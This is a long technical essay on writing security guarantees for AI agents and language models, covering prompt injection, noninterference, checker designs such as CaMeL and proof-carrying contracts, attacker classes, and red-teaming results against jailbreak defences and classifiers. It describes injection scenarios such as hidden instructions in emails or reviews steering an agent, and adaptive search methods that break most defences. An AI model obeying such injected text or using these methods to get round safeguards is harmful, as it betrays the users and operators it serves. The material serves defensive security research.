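The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour some passages over others or mark which ones are data, but this only makes an attack less likely to work.

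David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. He says developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage with ordinary software. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the retailer's agent could request a refund, as the stranger could, but not issue one.

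In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and say that filtering an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also recommend "declarative safety contracts", with constraints that agents cannot override. One of their scenarios resembles the retailer's case. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent still relies on permissions granted when it started, so the attacker can use its account-management functions. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then move on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

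The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

### Why one run is not enough

The retailer wants text from strangers to have no influence on its agent's privileged actions, such as refunds. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it for secrets, where it means that secret data must not affect what an unprivileged user sees. For injections, the untrusted text takes the place of the secret. Let T(σ) be the trusted inputs in a run σ, such as the order records and the retailer's instructions, and let R(σ) be the privileged actions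 in that run. The agent M has the property if, for all runs σ and σ′ in M,

T(σ) = T(σ′) ⇒ R(σ) = R(σ′)

In words, the agent takes the same privileged actions in any two runs that differ only in untrusted text. Language models generate text partly at random, so a fair comparison must use the same random choices in both runs.

The definition needs two runs because hidden text can influence an agent without making it break policy. Suppose the retailer also lets the agent give a $20 goodwill credit whenever it thinks a customer has been treated badly. In one run, a customer asks about a delivery and gets an answer. In another, the records and the question are the same, but the message also contains hidden text, and the agent gives the credit. Both runs are within policy, so a checker can detect the hidden text's influence only by comparing them.

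An ordinary contract (A, G) can't express noninterference, because it applies to each run separately. An agent that never gives the credit and one that always does both ignore what the emails say, so a contract for noninterference should accept both. G must then contain all of their runs that satisfy A. Now suppose a third agent gives the credit only when an email contains hidden instructions to do so. Each of its runs is one that the first or second agent could have produced, so all of its runs that satisfy A are also in G, and the contract accepts it even though a stranger controls it.

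The retailer can avoid this by removing the agent's discretion. If G requires the agent to give a credit exactly when the courier's records show a parcel ten days late, the trusted inputs determine the action, and checking single runs is enough. But the agent can then no longer make the judgments the retailer may have wanted it for.

### Hypercontracts and security interfaces

Hypercontracts, which Incer and colleagues developed, can state the requirement without removing discretion. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hypercontract is a pair of sets of components (ℰ, 𝒮), where ℰ contains the permitted environments and 𝒮 contains the acceptable complete systems. The retailer would put into 𝒮 every system whose refunds are determined by the trusted inputs alone. That excludes the third agent because its refunds vary between runs with the same trusted inputs, even though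 each run is acceptable.

Contracts of this kind still have a quotient, an operation that computes what the rest of a system must do. Incer and colleagues demonstrate it on a circuit with a secret input and a public one. Two parts already have contracts about which information they let through, and the quotient gives a specification for the part the designer still has to add. If a provider promises little about how its model treats untrusted text, an integrator could similarly calculate what its own software must do.

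One pair of runs is enough to show that a system lacks noninterference. The retailer can test its agent by running it on the same order with and without a suspicious passage and comparing the refunds. But matching refunds show only that the tested passages had no effect on the refund, and an attacker will write new ones.

The theory of Bartocci and colleagues needs less detail. Designers only list which variables must not influence which others, without modelling how the influence works. In one of their examples, several parts of a car share a communication line, and readings from the wheel sensor must never affect the brakes. A first design that puts this requirement on the shared line alone fails the theory's check. The brakes respond to sensors that measure the distance to other cars, and wheel data could leave the line, pass through other equipment and come back in those sensors' signals.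 The designers must add an assumption that nothing outside the line carries wheel data into those signals, and a matching guarantee for the subsystem that sends them. Separate teams can then build each part without consulting one another.

The retailer needs to find similar indirect routes. Suppose its agent can't issue refunds but writes notes in the customer's file, and another program reads those notes when deciding on refunds. A stranger's email can then influence refunds through the file, even though the agent and the payment system have no direct connection. The retailer needs an assumption that no text derived from email reaches the refund program.

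The method depends on knowing which inputs can affect which outputs. A circuit designer can see this from the wiring. For a language model, David C's account implies that the only safe description is that every input can affect every output. So the theory would rule out any design in which a model both reads strangers' emails and controls refunds, which amounts to the rule about dropping privileges.

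Full noninterference would also make the agent useless, since customers ask for refunds by email and those emails must have some effect. The retailer has to choose which effects to allow. For example, it could let an email prompt an order check but let the courier's records decide the outcome, which would confine an attacker to a narrow interface.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts part of this into practice with two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts values the program needs, such as a date or an address, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. So hidden text in an email can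 corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

The design assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. A personal assistant usually meets this assumption, unless its owner tells it to do whatever an email says. The retailer's agent doesn't, because its requests come from the public. The retailer would have to write the plan itself, which works for late parcels but not for unusual complaints, because nobody can decide what to do before reading the customer's email. CaMeL also needs correct rules for what each tool may do with untrusted values. If the second model takes a false address from a forged notice and the rules allow credits to any address, the plan will run as intended but pay the stranger.

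### Checking each action outside the model

In other designs, the agent makes its own plans and the system checks what it tries to do. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to tasks that include charging a battery and scheduling power stations. A language model proposes several actions at a time, and a trusted program simulates them and rejects any that break a hard limit. When the program can't accept even the first action, a conventional solver supplies a safe one.

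One model broke the limits in 98% of trials when it acted directly. With the checker in place, no action that broke a limit took effect, whichever model proposed it. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew exactly how the checker worked and adjusted its proposals at every step. It caused no violations, but it forced the system to use the solver every time, so the AI saved no time. With a cooperative model, the power-station task ran nearly three times as fast at 2.1% extra cost.

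These results require an exact checker and a safe action that is always available. Zhou and colleagues show that an approximate checker, such as a classifier, can't replace the exact one, because it may let through an action that breaks a limit by less than the checker's error. An exact check is possible for batteries because their physical limits are known. The retailer can check exactly whether the courier's records show a parcel as ten days late, but not whether a customer has been treated badly. Its safe fallback is to hand the case to staff, who can also be fooled, and 500 hostile messages could give them 500 extra cases.

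*Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows a wider range of limits. The parties first write down the conditions that must hold throughout a task, and the agent then attaches to each tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call respects them. Software called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agent must spend at most €2,000 and may send a passport only to the designated consulate. The agent reads an email with a false instruction to send the passport elsewhere and tries to obey, but it can't prove that the recipient is approved, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

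The parties don't have to anticipate every way of causing harm, as they would with a list of permitted actions. A retailer could limit the month's total credits to $500, and the agent would have to prove that each new credit stays within that limit. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely, provided the proof checker and the Airlock's software work, the tool descriptions are accurate, and the conditions express what the parties want.

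These conditions apply to each run separately, so they don't provide noninterference. Hidden text could still persuade the travel agent to choose the most expensive hotels that fit the budget. The agent is also allowed to book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a second AI model that looks at photos and reviews, and the contract treats that rating as true. Anyone can write a hotel review, so a hotel that hid instructions in its own reviews might raise its rating to 7. The Airlock would then accept a correct proof based on a false rating.

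## Attackers of limited capability as part of the environment

The Airlock can block a payment no matter who controls the agent, but no program can check exactly whether the text of an answer breaks G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack). G1 therefore depends on the model's own safeguards, which will stop only some attackers. The provider can admit this in the contract by replacing the assumption "nobody attacks" with "nobody stronger than class B attacks", where class B is a stated limit on an attacker's time, skill, money, knowledge and access. The environment then includes every attacker in B, and G has to hold against all of them.

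### The retailer's contract with attackers in it

Suppose the provider defines B as one person who can program but has no practice in attacking AI models. This person spends up to 40 hours, sends up to 2,000 messages from one ordinary account and uses only published information. The retailer's contract becomes:

- A1′: no user is stronger than B.
- A2: the integrator uses the model for the purpose it declared, as before.
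- A3′: nobody who writes text the agent reads is stronger than B.
- G1′: whatever an attacker in B tries, the chance that the agent gives substantial help with a serious cyberattack is at most 1%.
- G2: the agent issues no refund outside policy, even if an author in B has hidden commands in an email.

The provider's promise now applies even when a user spends a weekend trying jailbreaks. If the best methods such users find work more than 1% of the time, the provider has broken the contract.

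G1′ needs a probability because an ordinary contract describes sets of behaviours, and a set can't separate a novice from an expert. A novice could type any message that an expert could write, if only by luck. The set of runs that B might produce therefore contains the expert's jailbreak too, and a G1 without a probability would have to hold for every possible text. Novices differ from experts in how likely they are to find the right message. If a stands for one attacker's whole method, the provider promises that

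max over all a in B of P(M breaks G1 when it faces a) ≤ ε

where ε is 0.01 in the example. The promise covers the best method available to anyone in B, so a low average across all of them isn't enough.

### Limits on time and queries

Cryptographers have used this form for decades. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) rate an encryption scheme by the greatest advantage over guessing that any attacker with stated resources can gain. In lecture slides from Purdue University, a function with a secret key is (t, q, ε)-secure if no program that runs for at most time t and makes at most q queries can tell its outputs from random ones with an advantage above ε.

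Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from time because attackers usually find it harder to get messages that the victim has encrypted than to compute on their own machines. The distinction carries over well to AI. The queries are messages to the model, and the provider can see, limit and charge for them. Attackers can also spend time out of the provider's sight, for example by practising on a similar model they have downloaded.

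Even a good encryption scheme can become less secure as it encrypts more data under one key. Cipher block chaining, a popular method, splits a message into blocks and mixes each block with the previous result. Bellare and colleagues prove a formula that limits the extra advantage an attacker can gain when this method is used. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the limit is about one in a million after 34 megabytes of data. After about 34 gigabytes it reaches one and no longer guarantees any security, even if the cipher itself is perfect. Users avoid this by using the formula to decide when to change the key.

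A limit on an attacker's computing time also offers less protection as computers get faster. *CSE 5852*, a set of lecture notes (Fuller, 2016), considers a scheme that withstands 2^60 operations. A desktop computer that performs 2^33 operations a second would need about four years to perform them. (Fuller writes 34 years, but his own figures give four.) A supercomputer that performs 2^53 a second would need 128 seconds. If the designer raises the limit to 2^80, the supercomputer would need four years. But computing power has traditionally doubled about every 18 months, and at that rate a supercomputer built nine years later would need only 24 days. With a limit of 2^128, the original supercomputer would need roughly 100,000 times the age of the universe.

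A limit on queries means little without a limit on what each answer reveals. In an example from Vanegue's *Adversarial Logic*, a server holds a secret number between 0 and 255. An attacker who learns only that a guess is wrong may need 256 tries. If the server also reports whether the guess was too high or too low, nine are enough. If the provider's refusals reveal which safeguard stopped a message, the 2,000 messages in B's limit may reveal far more than 2,000 blind guesses would.

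### Limits on channels

Another approach makes no assumption about the attacker's skill and instead restricts what the attacker can access. *Compositional System Security with Interface-Confined Adversaries* (Garg, Franklin and colleagues, 2010) models attackers who can use only certain functions of a system but may combine them in any way. Its example is a file system in which students hand in homework. A teacher's program gives each student permission to read and write one file, and the aim is to prove that nobody else can change that file.

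Part of the proof shows that no student can gain the right to hand out permissions. Only the teacher has this right at the start. The teacher's program never passes it on, and the file system refuses any request to add a permission if the requester lacks the right. So if no student had the right up to a given moment, no student can gain it at that moment. The argument does not refer to the students' programs, so it covers a clever student as well as a careless one.

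The retailer can get the same kind of guarantee for G2. If its payment software follows the courier's records and pays only the account that placed the order, even a state intelligence service writing to the mailbox can get no more than an ordinary customer.

The guarantee covers only the channels the designer has listed. *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, by Datta, Franklin and colleagues, describes a security chip that records a fingerprint of each program a computer loads, so that someone elsewhere can check what the computer is running. This was sound as long as only programs already in the record could add to it. A later version of the standard introduced an instruction that starts an unrecorded program with full access to the chip, and such a program can add false fingerprints. Datta and colleagues report that the proof failed at this instruction, which exposed the attack.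 In other systems, designers had forgotten that attached devices can write directly to memory. The retailer risks adding an unlisted channel each time it gives the agent a new tool or a memory.

An agent may also run code it finds online, so an attacker's program may end up inside the system. *System M* (2015) extends such proofs to software that runs code supplied by an attacker, provided the software takes adequate precautions.

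For G1, confining the attacker achieves much less. The attacker's channel is the message box, which accepts any text, so a proof would have to cover every text. The retailer could replace the box with a menu of six buttons and six fixed answers, which would secure G1 completely but leave no reason to use a language model. The provider can still withhold more powerful channels, such as the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour). Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and a company that publishes them for download makes them available to every attacker.

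### Limits on the attacker's profile

Security engineers who cannot calculate t, q and ε describe the attacker instead. Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme under which laboratories test the security of IT products, rates the "attack potential" needed to exploit a weakness. The evaluator considers the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that an attacker would need. The classes are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

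A product that claims to withstand Basic attackers fails if the evaluator finds a weakness that such an attacker could exploit in the product's intended environment. If only a stronger attacker could exploit the weakness, the evaluator reports it as "residual" and the product can still pass. The report doesn't list everything a strong attacker could do. Evaluators at the lower levels typically won't recognise weaknesses that require very high attack potential, according to *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* from FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency.

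IEC 62443, the standard for industrial plants, has four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. Levels 3 and 4 cover sophisticated attackers who know industrial control systems, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive resources at level 4. Levels 2 to 4 also assume increasingly motivated attackers, whereas motivation is not one of Common Criteria's five factors.

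RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of operational capacity for attackers who want to steal a model's weights. They range from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. The report matches these to five security levels and identifies 38 ways to attack. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same five levels of attacker to protect research ideas, which can leak in a brief conversation. It describes its framework as conditional because it sets out what protection a given attacker would probably require without prescribing one for every idea, so a company still has to choose which attacker to plan for.

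The theft levels also matter to the retailer's contract. Refusals don't help once a thief has the weights, so G1′ has the further assumption that the provider keeps the weights from anyone able and willing to steal them.

### The score of a six-hour jailbreak

Suppose an expert needs six hours to find a jailbreak that gets the retailer's agent to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator could rate this attack on the general Common Criteria scale, since there is none specific to language models. The table uses the point values from version 3.1 of the scheme's methodology, which preceded the 2022 edition. It also includes a team of experts from different fields who need three weeks, and a beginner who copies the expert's jailbreak from a forum.

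| Factor | Expert, six hours | Team of experts, three weeks | Beginner with the published jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Class | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

Totals from 0 to 9 count as Basic, so the expert's jailbreak falls into the lowest class. An expert's attack can rank this low because the scale also covers products such as smart cards, where an attacker may need laboratory equipment, confidential design documents and months of work. Anyone can reach a public model with an ordinary laptop, so only time and expertise add points here. A product with this weakness would fail even an evaluation that required resistance only to Basic attackers.

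The provider can raise the score by making access harder. If the expert lost a few dozen accounts to bans, an evaluator might rate the opportunity as moderately difficult and add 4 points. The total would then be 10, the lowest score in the Enhanced-Basic range.

Common Criteria also adds the factors, so more time can make up for less skill. A beginner who needed six weeks to find the jailbreak would score 7, one point more than the expert. Experiments are needed to determine whether six weeks of persistence equals six hours of expertise against a language model, and the answer probably differs between safeguards.

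### The attackers AI developers name

AI developers use attacker classes mostly to decide when a model has become dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, who could use the model to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Microsoft's "High" level concerns people of low to medium skill who could carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. Its "Critical" level includes both low-skilled people and well-resourced experts. The listed thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe abilities or damage and name no attacker, although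 Anthropic's biological classifier is meant to stop novices.

Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks generally say little about skilled, well-resourced groups, such as those working for states. It suggests that these groups may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but concedes that they could do great harm. The espionage campaign of September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for most of the hands-on work, weakens the case for leaving such groups out.

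A threshold of this kind also differs from A1′ because it concerns how much a person would gain from the model's help, while A1′ concerns who can get past the safeguards. Someone can be a novice at hacking and an expert at jailbreaks, or can buy jailbreaks from an expert. If a provider says that its safeguards are meant for "novices", it should specify what they are novices at.

### Missing hard problems

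Cryptographers can defend a claim about every attacker in a class because they derive it from the assumed security of something that many people have tried and failed to break. For example, Bellare and colleagues prove that an attacker's advantage against counter mode, a common way to encrypt long messages, is at most twice the best advantage that anyone with the same time could gain against the function underneath. Anyone who broke counter mode would therefore have a way to attack that function. The function's security is still an assumption, but experts have tested it for years and many products rely on it.

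Nobody has shown that jailbreaking a language model requires solving a problem that mathematicians consider hard, so the provider has to rely on trials. Suppose 300 people who fit B each try for 40 hours, and none succeeds. The provider can then be 95% confident that such people succeed less than 1% of the time on average. But G1′ requires that the best method available to anyone in B succeed less than 1% of the time, and a method that none of the 300 thought of could work every time. Trials can disprove G1′ by turning up one reliable jailbreak, but they cannot prove it.

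Cryptographers can also stay ahead of attackers by lengthening keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, and adds very little work for the user. A provider can add classifiers and more training, but it doesn't know in advance whether this will double the attacker's work or leave it unchanged, and stricter classifiers block more requests from honest customers.

### Attackers who change class

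A person's attacker class can change overnight, because once the expert publishes the six-hour jailbreak, any beginner who reads it can do what only the expert could do before. Common Criteria notes that readily available information can substantially enhance an attacker's potential, and requires evaluators to search public sources for known weaknesses. In the retailer's contract, B may use anything published, so publication puts the provider in breach until it has repaired the safeguard.

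People in B can also pool their work. If 1,000 of them spend 40 hours each and share their results on a forum, each stays within the limit, but together they have put in 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Frontier Model Forum raises a related open question about the combined effect of many novices who each gain a little. A limit in the style of (t, q, ε) can handle pooling, because t and q can stand for the totals of everyone who cooperates. The provider would then have to set t and q high enough for a whole forum, which makes the promise harder to keep.

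Automation reduces the effort an attack takes even if nobody learns anything new. OpenAI already tests its models with automated attackers, and other people can build them too. Suppose, for illustration, that the effort needed to find a jailbreak halves every year. A safeguard that takes 160 hours to break today is well outside the 40-hour limit, but it will be at the limit in two years and take only five hours to break in five. Defenders can use the same tools to find the jailbreaks first, so the net effect could favor either side. Because the effort needed can change over time, a limit in hours needs a date, as Fuller's 2^80 does.

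A state can exceed any limit that a provider is likely to promise. It can pay a hundred experts for a year, buy unpublished jailbreaks, or bypass the safeguards by stealing the weights. Even a channel limit, which holds against any level of skill, fails if somebody bribes the administrator who controls the payment software. A contract limited to B at least excludes such attackers openly, through A1′, but this does not help the people harmed by a state's cyberattack, and these may be the worst attacks. The provider needs a separate argument for these attacks, for example that it vets the customers who can use the strongest capabilities.

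### Limits with a date

Security engineers have the same problems and still find stated limits useful. Fuller says real deployments must use concrete figures, based on the designers' best estimate of how long an attack would take with current computers. When computers get faster, users move to longer keys. Common Criteria laboratories test one identified version of a product against a stated class of attacker, using what people know at the time.

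A provider could write G1′ as a statement that names the model and classifier versions, the class B, the date of the last trials and an expiry date, perhaps three months later. The guarantee would lapse early if the provider changed the model. When someone published a working jailbreak, the provider would have to repair the safeguard within a stated time, such as three days. If this happened every two months and each repair took three days, the guarantee would be false for about 5% of the year, and the retailer could decide whether to switch off the riskier features on those days.

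This answers the objection that limits become outdated, but only for a provider that can re-test and repair faster than attackers improve. A company that serves the model from its own computers has a fair chance of doing so, but if it has published the weights, its limit can only fall.

Dated limits also work better for harms that mostly stop once the flaw is repaired. If a jailbreak makes the agent write rude poems, a repair on the third day ends most of the harm, but an attacker who has received working attack code keeps it after the repair. Fuller makes a similar point about secrets, for which four years of protection may not be enough. For G1′, the provider would have to base B and its expiry date on how long the answer stays dangerous, which may be much longer than the model stays on sale.

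## What red teaming shows about an attacker who adapts

A provider that promises to withstand attackers in class B needs evidence that those attackers can't get past its safeguards. This evidence usually comes from red teams that tried and failed. How much their failure proves depends on who they were, how long they tried, and whether they could change their methods after seeing how the safeguards responded.

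### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a system and counts how many succeed. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing systems, but the defender may have designed the system with the same list in mind. Suppose the provider collects 1,000 published jailbreaks, and the classifier in front of the retailer's agent blocks every one. A program that only searched for those exact texts would also block them all, but an attacker could get past it by changing a few words.

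In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the defence works, study its responses and adjust. Assuming that the enemy knows the system is an old rule in cryptography, which Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for in 1883.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models has lost the habit of testing defences against attackers who adapt. They adaptively attacked twelve defences, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attack succeeded. All their methods follow the same cycle of proposing texts, scoring them, keeping the best and trying again. One method uses the target model's internal numbers to choose better words, but Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of method unreliable. Another trains an attacker model on the scores it receives. A third keeps a pool of promising texts and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve them,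 for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a contest for human attackers.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
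| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |

In most rows, success means the attacker got the forbidden answer or made the model carry out the hidden command. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy when it did the attacker's task in place of its own, which was about the same as with no defence.

Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search program succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy task and compares its behavior in the two runs. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the method secret helped only a little.

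More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. People collectively beat all 29, while the program beat 69% of them. Much of the human advantage came from the number of people trying. Hundreds of people attempted some of the challenges, and of the three who attempted all 29, only one did better than the program, beating 75%.

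Some of the experiments' limitations favour the attackers. The search program received the filters' confidence scores, which a provider can hide. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacks generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Even so, successful searches were usually short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and defence.

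They left out designs such as CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on these designs were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. The results are therefore evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, but not against those that keep such text from steering the agent.

A smaller study had already found the same pattern. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight defences on two types of agent. Their adaptive attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time, more often than attacks had succeeded against the undefended agents.

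Persistence alone also helps an attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time with their opening message and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds to react to the responses. Some of that gain doesn't require adapting, because the agents treated each message as a new conversation, and 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The pooled successes of three attacker models included up to 2.4 times as many distinct attacks as the best model found alone.

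Jain and colleagues also found that averages can hide a weak spot. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and only 7% on GPT-5.4. For an attacker who wants that result, the 60% rate matters more than the average.

### Thousands of hours against deployed safeguards

Most of the twelve broken defences came from research papers, and AI companies have put far more effort into preventing misuse of their models' most dangerous capabilities. The longest public record is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, has a model generate examples of each, and trains classifiers on the examples. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across most forbidden requests in a field. Someone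 trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be much less useful.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417, based on their own accounts) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

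In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if one tester in 340 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will include no such person about 58% of the time.

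In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used paid testers to compare four later systems. They counted "high-risk" flaws, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which judges requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
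| One classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first of these systems, one in the next, and none in the last two. The production system blocked only 0.05% of ordinary requests during a month-long trial, so it is practical, unlike the prototype.

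It's less certain that the production system is also the hardest to break. If its true flaw rate were the same as the earliest system's, the testers would on average have found about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The comparison would need several times as many attempts to be convincing.

The production system's design may also be better because it combines a classifier with a probe, a simple program that reads the protected model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that these two agree less about which attacks look harmful than two ordinary classifiers do, and that the combination catches more. This is some evidence that a company can deliberately build layers that make different mistakes.

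### Hours and dollars from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from many companies and measures how long its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies of AISI, probably describes the same comparison, with the time rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

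Davies attributes the progress to engineering effort. A model's general ability explains only about 10% of the differences in how well models resist jailbreaks, so providers can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable. Protection also varies by type of misuse. In one comparison, it lasted 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Strong protection against biological misuse is therefore weak evidence of how well the retailer's agent would keep G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack).

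The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. According to a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

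For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, or $24 for hacking alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

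The cheapest attack on Grok 4.5 costs at most $58, and a cleverer attacker can only lower that figure. The $14,000 applies only to an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks. AISI's experts had already broken pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 within hours, and even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $3,000. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the gap, but people also look for attacks in different places than a toolkit that recombines known tricks.

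### What a failed attack leaves open

When every attack in a test fails, the result limits the success rate only for the kind of attack that the testers tried. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every fixed attack in a set of about 80 cases. After n failed attacks and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which gives about 4% for the fixed attacks. The search program then succeeded in 75% of the cases.

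The same happened with a strong safeguard, Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system. Their paid testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Another problem is that most searches end before they succeed, so the tester knows only that success would have taken longer than the time spent. Statisticians call such data censored. Suppose ten testers each have 40 hours, and two find a jailbreak, one after 20 hours and the other after 30. The group spent 20 + 30 + 8 × 40 = 370 hours on two successes, which is 185 hours per jailbreak if the chance of success is the same in every hour. Averaging only the two successful searches would give 25 hours.

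Published figures often leave out failed attacks. The four universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's earlier design took 27 hours on average, but this excludes the hours of testers who found none. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries for successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting, but the search succeeded in only 47% of cases and stopped at 800 queries in the rest. With the failures included, the median is above 800 by an unknown amount.

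Correcting for this still leaves the assumption that the chance of success stays constant. Attackers learn, so their chances can rise suddenly. In Anthropic's public trial, all four successes came in the last two of seven days. The attacker model that Nasr and colleagues trained against Data Sentinel failed almost completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. A tester who had stopped just before that would have reported no successful attacks.

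A provider also needs to know how its testers differ from real attackers. Some differences make testing harder than a real attack:

- Testers stop once they have earned the reward. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so nobody had a reason to look for more.
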